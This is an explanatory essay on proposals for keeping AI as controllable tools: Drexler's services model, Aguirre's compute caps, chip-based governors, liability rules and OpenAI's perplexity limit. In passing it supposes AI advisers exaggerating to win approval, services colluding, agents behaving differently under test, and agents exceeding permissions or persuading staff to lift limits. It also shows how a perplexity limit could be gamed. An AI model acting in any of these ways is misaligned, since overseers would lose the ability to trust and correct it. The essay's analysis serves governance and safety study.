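He pictured all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor, and a gap between tiles is a job that no service can do yet. To find the right tile, software could represent each request *q* and each service *s* as a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculate

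similarity(*q*, *s*) = (*q* · *s*) / (|*q*| × |*s*|).

The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Suppose a space agency wants to estimate distances from photographs of Martian rocks, and the nearest match is a service for photographs of deserts. The software could try that service first. If the results were poor, it could send the request to a development service, which would create a new service by retraining the desert system on Martian photographs.

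The same method could speed up AI research. Drexler reasoned that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research. One service might look for better training algorithms while others design chips or write tests. Each improvement would help the other services, so progress could accelerate without any program improving itself. He cited experiments from 2017 in which software found better neural network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs it searched.

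Drexler thought basic research of this kind would need little supervision, because a better algorithm has no effect on the world until someone uses it. People would concentrate on supervising the applications. But a flaw in a basic algorithm could spread to every application built on it, and faster research would leave less time to find it. Drexler himself warned that the risks of AI could arrive sooner than people expected.

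### Designing and testing a drug

Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody would need to give the whole task to one system. His chapters on engineering design and biomedical research suggest roughly the following way to develop a drug.

| Service | What it receives | What it passes on | Where people decide |
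|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A health agency's request | A written list of aims and limits | The agency corrects and approves the list |
| Biological modelling | The aims and published research | Proteins that a drug might act on, with the evidence | Researchers choose a protein |
| Molecule design | The protein's shape and the required properties | Thousands of candidate molecules | Nobody reviews each one |
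| Simulation | The candidates | Predicted effects and a shortlist | Chemists review the shortlist |
| Criticism | The shortlist and predictions | Likely side effects and weak evidence | A committee chooses what to make |
| Laboratory automation | The chosen molecules and a test plan | Measurements on cells | Managers approve the budget and safety rules |
| Trial planning | The laboratory results | A plan for tests on patients | Regulators, doctors and patients give or refuse consent |
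| Monitoring | Reports from patients | Warnings of unexpected harm | Regulators can stop the drug's use |

If the simulator finds a problem, it returns its scores to the molecule designer, which tries again. This loop can run thousands of times without human involvement. The loops at later stages are slower because laboratory results take days and patient trials take years.

The people running the project have the goal of curing the disease, but no service in the table does. The molecule designer has information about chemistry and the protein's shape but not about patients or money, and its job ends when it hands over the candidate molecules. The trial planner can calculate how many patients a test needs but cannot recruit any. A plan to kidnap patients would require one system to have the goal of getting more patients, find them and act. This design divides those functions among several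 services and people.

Dividing the work does not prevent ordinary errors. The molecule designer might discover compounds that the simulator wrongly rates as safe, and the laboratory might not notice. A criminal could also use the same services to design a poison. Drexler accepted that his model would give dangerous people more power, but hoped other AI services would help detect them.

The committee also depends on honest advice. Drexler proposed scoring an adviser on how well its plan would work if people adopted it, rather than on what happens. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the committee adopts it and nothing otherwise. An accurate description persuades the committee 40 percent of the time, and an exaggerated one 80 percent. An adviser scored on actual results averages 4 points if it is accurate and 8 if it exaggerates. Under Drexler's rule, it earns 10 either way, so it gains nothing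 by exaggerating. He admitted that companies competing for customers might still prefer advisers that tell people what they want to hear.

Drexler expected people to give up some decisions. Missile defence and financial trading happen too fast for human approval, so competition would push people to automate them. Choosing a strategy is slower, and he argued that a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well offer people excellent options.

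### Would people still build agents?

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, found the model plausible but doubted that people would stop at services. In *Book Review* (2019), he reasoned that an agent able to invent entirely new strategies would outperform a service that suggests improvements to a human manager, so people would face pressure to build the agent eventually. Gwern's argument that agents are more efficient than tools leads to the same conclusion.

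Alexander also wondered whether some tasks need general intelligence. Nobody can train a system on many past examples of defence against nuclear attack, and people handle such problems with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler answered that a service can have broad knowledge and learn during a task while still working on a limited problem for a client. This fits his definition but makes it very broad, since a general system that can reason about almost anything and learn as it works would count as a service only because its assignment was limited.

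Alexander also worried that developers might produce a good general reasoner by letting it practise in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo practised against itself, and that this could create agents with drives of their own before anyone noticed. Drexler had considered such training and argued that a system could learn human skills through curiosity and exploration without acquiring human life goals. Developers could then apply those skills to bounded tasks, he argued, but he conceded that this kind of learning carries unique risks.

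Long projects raise a further difficulty, because somebody has to notice when a delay in the laboratory makes the trial plan obsolete, or when the chosen protein was a mistake and the team should start again. Drexler replied that coordination is itself a service. But a coordinator that can spend the budget, order experiments and revise the plan for ten years needs to know the whole goal, and it has most of the properties of an agent. To keep it a service, people would have to give it a limited assignment, perhaps three months and a fixed budget, and then decide whether to renew it. Each renewal takes time, so people would be under strong pressure to lengthen the assignments.

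Drexler thought that somebody would probably build open-ended agents unless others actively prevented it, but that a world already using advanced services could defend itself. Critics answered that a group hoping to seize power would have a strong reason to build its agent before those defences were ready. Drexler acknowledged that the services would also make the agent easier to build. His safety case therefore depends on the defences being ready before anyone builds such an agent.

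### Can a collection of services become an agent?

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, agreed that AI services would surpass people in many ways before any single system did so in general. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge into something like one agent with a goal. He thought Drexler's model might describe the first stage of AI development better than the truly dangerous stage.

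Drexler's main reply draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though maximising the average value of a numerical score called utility. Many AI safety researchers modelled advanced AI this way. Drexler pointed out that even if every service meets the conditions, the collection of services need not.

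A standard example from voting theory shows how this can happen. Three services evaluate plans A, B and C, and the collection adopts whichever plan a majority prefers.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost evaluator | A | B | C |
| Safety evaluator | B | C | A |
| Speed evaluator | C | A | B |

Two of the three services rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B than C, and C than A. The collection therefore has no single goal in the theorem's sense, even though each service is consistent.

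This shows that a collection of services need not be an agent, but it could still behave like one. A company's departments also disagree, yet the company can pursue profit for decades and resist attempts to close it. Drexler accepted much of this. He wrote that no clear line separates agents from other systems, and that evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler parts. He called for more research on when services might develop agent-like behaviour by accident, and thought systems people deliberately build to make money would be especially difficult.

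He was more confident about preventing services from conspiring. A fixed program cannot negotiate or adapt to another program's plans, and developers can have rival systems check each other's work. These safeguards require the components to be independent. If the molecule designer, simulator and critic in the drug project share the same training, they may make the same mistake without conspiring.

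Drexler later stressed that he meant to add to research on dangerous agents, not replace it, and that under his framework such agents could emerge easily and perhaps unavoidably. In essays on what he called "open agencies", he adapted the framework to large language models. Some models would propose plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose which to carry out.

### What developers had built by late 2026

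Drexler expected broad ability to come from joining specialised systems. In 2019 he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. Developers have since trained single models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, that translate, write programs and answer questions about law and medicine. The specialised systems he described have often turned out to be the same general model with different instructions.

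People use these models in ways that are closer to his prediction. A program can send a model a contract to get a list of deadlines, then send the same model a piece of code to find errors. Each request has a limited purpose and ends with an answer. Developers still do most training centrally and release fixed versions, as Drexler described.

Using one model for every role weakens the safety benefits Drexler hoped for. A model trained only on chemistry cannot write a persuasive email, but a general model instructed to design molecules still can. The general model's limits come from its instructions, its access to other software and the people supervising it, all of which are easier to change than what a model has learned.

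Drexler also wrote that agents with general intelligence would offer "no compelling value". This may still be true of the agents he meant, which modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals. A coding agent such as Codex instead works on tasks that people assign. But companies clearly see value in general systems that choose their own steps for hours. Such an agent can count as a service only if "bounded" covers very large assignments.

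### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether many limited agents can organise themselves without a manager. Each agent is a language model with a fixed bid, some money, and instructions about when to act and what to do. At every step, the agents whose conditions for acting are met enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act receives a reward that depends on the final result.

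Suppose a planner bids 2 and a calculator then bids 5 to carry out the plan, which earns a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the calculator, for a profit of 3. The calculator pays 5 and receives 10, for a profit of 5. A planner whose plans don't help earn rewards attracts no valuable bids and loses money. Agents also pay rent, and the system replaces those that go bankrupt with corrected versions or with variations on rich agents. Each newcomer bids slightly more than its rivals, which guarantees it one trial.

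Qi and colleagues compared these markets with systems whose agents had access to everything the task required.

| Task | Market of limited agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% correct on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run | 45.0% for one agent with every tool |
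| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% and 5.0% for agents that share experience |
| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent |
| Sending data between cloud services (cost, lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | 930 for a program that evolves code |

The mathematics result is weaker than the paper's headline figure of 57 percent, because the market's average was below the single agent's score. The financial test had only 20 questions, so the average advantage there was one and a half questions. Removing the auction lowered that average only to 48.0 percent, but removing the corrected versions of failed agents lowered it to 26.0 percent, so replacing bad instructions seems to have mattered more than bidding.

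In the experiment most relevant to Drexler's argument, an agent with all four financial research tools joined a market of agents with one tool each. The number of generalists rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to one. Specialists in company filings and web searches kept multiplying, reaching about five to eight agents of each kind. Qi and colleagues think the generalist lost because its instructions accumulated broad advice for every situation, while each specialist's instructions became more precise.

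This supports Drexler's claim that dividing labour can be efficient, but the evidence comes from one set of financial questions and 30 training tasks. Every specialist was the same general model with different instructions and fewer tools. The experiment suggests that general models can benefit from narrow assignments, but it does not show whether developers could do without general models.

The market also sometimes produced solutions without independent checking. In the scientific tasks, an early solution to a physics problem took ten steps, including three by agents that verified the work. The agents that did the calculations later acquired instructions to check their own work, and a problem about purifying proteins then took only three steps, with no separate verifier. That answer received full marks, though verifiers returned for some harder problems. Because the system rewarded results,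 it created no incentive for separate checks that rarely changed them. A developer who wanted the independent critics in Drexler's design would have to require them.

Qi and colleagues also analysed what would happen if agents conspired. They proved that a conspiring group that keeps losing money to the rest of the market eventually goes bankrupt and is removed. A group that at least breaks even can survive and may form a monopoly.

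## Keep the Future Human: banning one combination of abilities

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has proposed laws against the kind of open-ended agent that Drexler expected somebody to build. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that governments should stop companies from building AI that is autonomous, general and more capable than people, and that tools could supply most of the benefits people want from such AI. Aguirre also runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, but he wrote the essay in his own name.

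### Four systems under the rule

Aguirre takes "AGI" to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means how well a system performs its tasks. A system with only one of these properties is usually easy to manage, while one with two is more useful but riskier and needs much more care. He proposes banning systems that combine all three.

An appendix to the essay defines when each property is strong. Autonomy is strong if a system can, or could easily be made to, carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. Generality is strong if a system has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at what it does best, and a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks.

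| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Weak, since it acts only within a game | Weak | Strong | Permitted |
| Small language model | Weak | Strong | Weak | Permitted |
| Driverless car | Strong | Weak | Strong if it drives as well as an expert | Permitted, with care |
| Coding agent of 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong in software and mathematics, less certain elsewhere | Probably on the forbidden side |

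Aguirre describes AlphaGo as capable but narrow, and a small language model as general but neither autonomous nor capable. He would leave driverless cars under existing regulation.

Coding agents are hard to classify. Aguirre counted GPT-4, a model from 2023, as general, and OpenAI's later o3 as strong in intelligence. Agents such as Codex add autonomy. A developer could still argue that they do not match experts across a broad enough range, and Hong's results would support this. The developer could also cite the essay's main text, which defines "full" AGI as performing essentially every human cognitive task at or above the level of top experts, which no current agent does. But regulators would use the appendix, which sets a lower threshold.

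### How strict the ban is

The appendix divides AI systems into five risk tiers. Most of the requirements involve a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | A safety case in some countries, depending on the risk and use |
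| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The authority approves a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Any system above either limit on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The absolute prohibition therefore applies to computing power and not to the combination of properties. A company could in principle build an RT-3 system if it could guarantee that people would stay in control. Aguirre thinks nobody can guarantee this yet, so the requirement would work as a ban until someone could.

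Aguirre expected new regulation to take years, so he also proposed changing liability law, which he thought governments could do sooner. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. If such a system destroyed a hospital's records, the hospital would not need to prove negligence. Liability would also be "joint and several", so the hospital could claim the full amount from any company involved in making the system, and the companies would divide the bill among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and a judge could order a company to stop a dangerous project.

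A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, provably controllable or trained with relatively little computing power. Aguirre wants these exemptions, which lawyers call safe harbours, to steer investment towards such systems by giving companies a financial reason to use a narrow system when it could solve a customer's problem.

### Whether a capable model can stay passive

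Critics of tool AI have argued since 2011 that a few lines of code can turn an adviser into an agent. If so, a rule that permits clever advisers but forbids clever agents would be easy to evade. Aguirre partly concedes this in a footnote, writing that improving any of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to have only a limited ability to plan, or building advisers that avoid questions about what to do.

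Aguirre's definitions close this loophole, because a passive system must have very little ability to act "even under modest modification". A company could not sell a chatbot as passive if the same model ran its coding agent. But this condition also rules out more systems. Aguirre lists smart, general and passive "oracles" among the useful things that people could still build, yet the leading chatbots of 2026 would fail his test because their developers have already turned the models behind them into agents. The systems still allowed would mostly be narrow ones, and general ones that fall short of expert performance.

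### The limits on computing power

People can disagree about whether a system is autonomous or general, so Aguirre wanted a backup limit that inspectors could measure. He chose compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). He would prohibit any system that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Companies would have to report any system that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

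| System or threshold | Training compute in FLOP | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | About 2 × 10²⁰ | One five-millionth |
| Reporting threshold | 10²⁵ | 1% |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 2% |
| Upper end of Aguirre's range for leading models in early 2025 | 10²⁶ | 10% |
| Highest level that could qualify for the safe harbour | 10²⁶ | 10% |
| Cap | 10²⁷ | 100% |

The cap on running speed exists because a model can also improve by thinking for longer. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought, so the cap would let it run at least 10,000 times faster. The o3 model reasoned at much greater length, using by his estimate 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a test of abstract reasoning. At the cap, o3 would need 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle, about as long as a competent person. The cap would therefore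 have kept the most compute-intensive reasoning of early 2025 to roughly human speed.

In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that the training cap was larger than the compute used to train any existing system. The largest models were then within about a factor of ten of the cap, so a tenfold increase in training compute would have been enough to cross it. It is not clear from published figures whether a company has done so since. Models perform better in 2026, but this does not prove that any of them crossed the cap, because developers also learn to get more from the same amount of compute.

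Outsiders would struggle to calculate a model's total compute because Aguirre counts all the computing that could have affected the result, not just the final training run. If a company uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the small model's total includes the compute that trained the large one. This prevents companies from using a small copy to hide how much compute went into the original. But it also means that only the company has the necessary records, so his proposal starts with compulsory reporting.

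### Enforcement through chips

Aguirre compares advanced AI chips to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to make. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. He argues that if governments agreed on a limit, they would need the cooperation of only a handful of firms to enforce it.

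Part of the enforcement could be built into the chips. Each chip would contain a secret cryptographic key and would need regular permission from an outside body, which Aguirre calls a "governor", to keep running in a large cluster. The governor could switch off a model by withholding permission. It could also check a chip's location by timing how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most about 150 kilometres away. Similar controls could limit the size of a cluster by restricting which chips may connect to each other. Aguirre expects complaints about privacy and surveillance, and replies that the governor would receive usage figures without seeing anyone's data or models.

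Better algorithms are a bigger problem for this plan. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate applied to the most capable models, then after *t* years a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁷ FLOP model with

10²⁷ / 2.5ᵗ FLOP.

The computation needed to build an equally capable model falls to 4 × 10²⁶ after one year, about 6 × 10²⁵ after three, and roughly 10²⁵ after five, which is the threshold where reporting begins. Faster chips would add to the difficulty, since the same computation would fit into smaller clusters that are harder to find.

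Aguirre accepts that a fixed limit would not be useful for long at that rate. He would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improved, and he presents the plan as a way to gain time. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking (*AI*, 2025), he called compute caps "a pretty blunt instrument" and relied on safety standards and liability for the more complicated cases. But to keep lowering the cap, the agency would still have to measure how capable a model with a given amount of compute had become.

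### A number and a reason to believe it

Aguirre requires tools to be under "meaningful human control". This means that people must be closely involved in the work and make the key decisions, and that where a system acts by itself, its developers must guarantee limits on what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, for example the average time a component runs before it fails.

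The number matters because a small risk adds up. Suppose a company promises that an agent will exceed its permissions less than once in every million hours of work. If 1,000 copies ran day and night, they would work 8.76 million hours a year, and the promise would allow almost nine breaches in that time.

Justifying the number is harder. If the company relied only on testing, it would need about three million hours without a breach to be 95 percent confident of its promise, because at a rate of one breach per million hours, the chance of seeing none in that time is about 5 percent. This also assumes that the agent behaves in use as it did in testing, which is doubtful for a system that can recognise a test.

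Aguirre therefore hopes to rely on formal proof. A test checks a program in some of the situations it could encounter, while a formal proof shows mathematically that a property holds in all of them. For example, an agent might be able to pay bills only through a small piece of ordinary software with a limit of £100 a day. Programmers could prove that no sequence of requests from the agent would make the software pay more. The proof would not rule out unwise payments, or the agent persuading an employee to raise the limit.

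Aguirre says such proofs already work for short programs and simple properties. He hopes AI will help people write them for more complex software around an AI system, and eventually for the AI itself. Claude Fable 5.2's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem makes part of this hope look more realistic than it did in 2025. But nobody has stated "this system will stay under human control" as exactly as mathematicians can state that theorem. Claude Fable 5.2 is also a general agent, so the best assistant for writing these proofs may belong in tier RT-3.

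### What people would keep and what they would lose

Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. Physics already has physicists and medicine has medical researchers, he argues, so the quickest safe way forward is to give them better tools. AlphaFold shows how much a narrow system can do with a tiny fraction of the permitted compute. He also describes systems between narrow and general. A developer could spend half its compute on training a general model and the other half on making it excellent in one field. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models like GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of growth even if nobody ever trained a larger one. (Aguirre also contributed to the Foresight Institute's scenario of a world with tool AI in 2035.)

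Aguirre concedes that cures for disease would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". He argues that cures would be worth little if a race to build AGI led to war or social collapse. Rushing may also be irreversible, he argues, whereas people who wait can still build AGI once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone would then receive the benefits.

"Almost everyone" is true only if the delay is short. People with fatal illnesses cannot wait, and if the delay lasted a generation, a large share of people alive today would miss the benefits. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much waiting reduces the danger, which is a question of choosing policies under uncertainty. The loss also depends on what general agents can do that tools cannot, and Aguirre wrote before the agents of 2026 had solved open problems in mathematics and physics.

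Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of his chapter on tools, compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can still kill someone, and AGI to a pet tiger. A person who wants a chemical weapon must now find and persuade a team of chemists, but a sufficiently capable tool would provide the same skill and follow every instruction. Aguirre thinks companies can prevent this if they control access to their systems. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to modify, users can remove its safeguards, so he would restrict what companies may release.

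Tools can also impersonate people, which makes fraud more convincing and fills public debate with fake citizens. Aguirre would ban such impersonation and require labels showing where content came from. He expects fewer jobs to disappear entirely than with AGI, but still thinks large job losses are probable over a period of years. He suggests a guaranteed income or a share in public assets, along with better pay for work that is hard to automate.

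*Keep the Future Human* is more pessimistic about manipulation. Social media companies already compete to hold people's attention, and the paper predicts that AI will create addictive material for a single person and adjust it to that person's reactions. It says society's failure to control social media "does not bode well". One remedy it proposes is an AI assistant with a legal duty to its user, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

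Concentrated power would remain a danger too. If a few companies own the best tools, they gain much of the wealth and influence the tools create. Publishing the models would spread that power more widely but would conflict with Aguirre's restrictions on release. He suggests publicly owned AI, payments to people whose data trained the models, and a public fund that holds shares in AI companies. Asked whether people could manage all these risks, he answers "a clear...maybe", and only while tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Developers have since gone well beyond that level.

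### The Pro-Human AI Declaration and "A Better Path"

In January 2026 campaigners met in New Orleans and agreed on a set of principles, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The declaration keeps the contrast between AI that replaces people and "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that help them, but drops the central rule of Aguirre's essay. It contains no compute caps and does not prohibit systems merely for combining autonomy, generality and high capability.

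The Declaration instead calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The wording closely follows a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025. The ban would not cover a general agent that matched human experts. But if the agent were highly autonomous and not obviously controllable, independent overseers would have to review it before development began and could prohibit it.

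| Subject | Aguirre's essay, 2025 | Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main prohibition | Systems above the compute caps, and in effect full AGI | Superintelligence |
| Condition for lifting it | An international agreement, perhaps after provable guarantees of safety | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Measurable limit | 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second | None |
| Designs it would forbid | Among others, systems that deceive, replicate or improve themselves | Systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction |
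| Liability | Strict liability for systems with all three properties | Liability for defects, false claims and inadequate safety controls |

The Declaration also covers subjects that the essay barely discusses or omits. It would deny AI legal personhood, protect children from emotional manipulation and require companies to test chatbots for effects on mental health before release. These provisions helped attract a wide coalition. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), its backers included labour unions, religious groups, progressives and the conservative strategist Steve Bannon. In polling that the Future of Life Institute reported in March 2026, 83 percent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Few people would disagree with that statement, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters would accept a particular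 limit and its drawbacks.

Aguirre developed his argument further in "A Better Path for AI", a 2026 series of essays that he discussed that May in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. He now describes four races: to capture people's attention, to win their emotional attachment, to automate their work and to build superintelligence. The 2025 essay concentrated on where the race to superintelligence would lead, while the series pays more attention to products that companies already sell. An AI companion designed to make a lonely person dependent on it may be neither very capable nor very autonomous, so the three-part rule could allow it even though Aguirre now opposes such products.

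In the episode, he proposes building tools for particular purposes and keeping them under human control, with liability, limits on access, guardrails outside the AI and international cooperation. In his earlier Clearer Thinking interview, he had also argued for starting from the problem to be solved, and complained that someone who wants help with a calendar now gets a system that also covers nuclear physics and virology.

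### Rivalry between the United States and China

A country that stops at 10²⁷ FLOP while its rival carries on may lose its economic and military lead without making anyone safer. Dawn reports that prominent critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the Future of Life Institute of slowing innovation and ceding ground to China.

Aguirre replies that the critics misjudge what winning the race would bring. If a government expects the winner to control superintelligence, it has a strong reason to race, and a rival's restraint only makes winning easier. But if no one could control superintelligence, winning would be as disastrous as losing. Both governments would then have a selfish reason to stop their own companies, and would want to stop everyone else too. He told Clearer Thinking that persuading decision-makers of this was his "job one".

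The argument depends on both governments being nearly certain that they could not control the AI. A government that saw even a modest chance of control might prefer to take the risk itself rather than leave it to a rival. Aguirre's plan allows for some distrust. The United States would first halt training runs above the cap, press other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. It would then negotiate a treaty with China and other countries that can make advanced chips. A new agency would verify compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material, and countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips.

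Aguirre compares this to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which worked once the United States and the Soviet Union supported it. That treaty was easier for them to support, because they kept their own weapons and asked others to go without, whereas under Aguirre's plan the leading powers would have to give up the technology themselves. His other precedent fits better. Armies have chosen, without being forced, not to breed cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although he thinks they probably could. He admits that attempts to stop major powers from getting a technology they badly want have a poor record.

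Some evidence suggests that the race is less fixed than the critics assume. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. Virginia Dignum, in *Thinking in Public*, describes a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which employees of the leading companies asked the American government to support an international effort to slow down. More than 1,300 of them, including chief executives, had signed it by July 2026. Supporting a slowdown does not mean supporting Aguirre's ban, however, and any agreement would still need a measure that both sides trusted.

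### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI offered a candidate measure in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes tracking how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). The measure applies to a model that has finished pretraining, in which it learns from a huge collection of text, but that developers have not yet trained further to solve problems or act as an assistant.

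The test shows the model a text it has never seen and asks, at each point, how probable it thought the fragment that actually came next. If the model gave the fragments probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss, a score where lower is better, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct fragment rose from about 37 to 47 percent. Under the proposal, companies would agree on a series of limits and would not cross each one until they had reached a set milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people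 AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November.

Perplexity avoids the main weakness of Aguirre's compute caps, because a better algorithm that produces a better predictor from the same compute shows up as a lower loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from METR favoring perplexity over compute alone for this reason, because much recent progress seems to come from greater efficiency.

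Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the attempt to find a shared measure. But he objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would encourage companies to rely on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, both have a loss of about 0.904, according to The Rupture Brief, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. The difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining, which a limit on loss would not restrict.

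A limit could even make matters worse. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Bengio similarly worries about training models for results.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best models' overall capability, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could cut the pace of progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply to them, particularly once they could improve only the later stages.

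The limit is easy to game partly because a company near it would want a worse score, and getting one takes no skill. Each company now tests its models on its own private code. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its owner changes the test so that one fragment in twenty comes from a random password, with a loss of 5. The average becomes 0.95 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 5, or about 0.97. With that score, a model able to solve open mathematical problems would look almost as weak as GPT-3.5.

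Aguirre's caps are harder to fake in this way, because chips use electricity and a hardware meter does not depend on which test the company chooses, but the caps become less informative each year. Kaplan's post also mentions outside evaluators who work inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay does. These evaluators could make scores comparable by running every company's models on the same secret text. They would still have to test the finished systems separately, since reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining score.

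## The Foresight Institute's Tool AI scenario for 2035

Rules such as Aguirre's determine what companies may not build, but not how people would live with the tools that remained, how they would earn money or whether they would like the result. In August 2025, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, tried to describe such a world in *AI Pathways*. *AI Pathways* contains two scenarios of 2035 by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, one based on tool AI and the other on "d/acc", an approach that favours defensive technology and spreads control of it widely.

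Petrini and Erkers interviewed researchers and technologists, then revised their drafts over several rounds of feedback. In a notice on LessWrong, the Foresight Institute calls the scenarios starting points for critique and "not predictions or endorsements". The scenarios are still partly normative, because the project grew out of a wish to describe realistic and desirable futures, and the Institute invites readers on the project's front page to choose the one they would most like to help create.

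### Which systems may act

The front page defines tool AI as advanced, controllable systems, "often narrow in scope, that speed progress without replacing human judgment". The Foresight Institute's launch post instead emphasises limited agency, describing systems that assist people and do not act autonomously. As with earlier definitions of a tool, a driverless car fits the front page's definition better, while a chatbot that only answers questions fits the launch post's better.

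To share wealth, Petrini and Erkers propose public funds that own shares in "AI infrastructure, robotics fleets, and automated production facilities". A warehouse robot would be of little use if it needed approval before lifting each box, so some machines in the scenario must act by themselves. People would decide what a factory makes, how fast it runs and when it stops, but not each movement of a robot arm. The most consistent reading of "Tool AI" here is that narrow systems may act within a fixed job, while more general ones mainly advise.

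That is close to Aguirre's rule against combining autonomy, generality and high capability, but vaguer. The front page refers to avoiding "too much" general or agentic intelligence, which gives a regulator no threshold to apply. A coding agent that asks about consequential decisions and makes the rest itself could be allowed or ruled out.

### Whether tools protect jobs

Tools that leave judgment to people may seem to leave them their jobs as well, but this does not follow. Suppose that an accountancy firm employs 100 people and a new tool lets each of them do twice as much. The firm cuts its prices by half. If customers then buy 20 percent more accountancy, the firm needs only 60 accountants. If they buy twice as much, it still needs 100, and if they buy two and a half times as much, it needs 125. In general,

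new number of jobs = old number × (growth in demand ÷ growth in output per worker),

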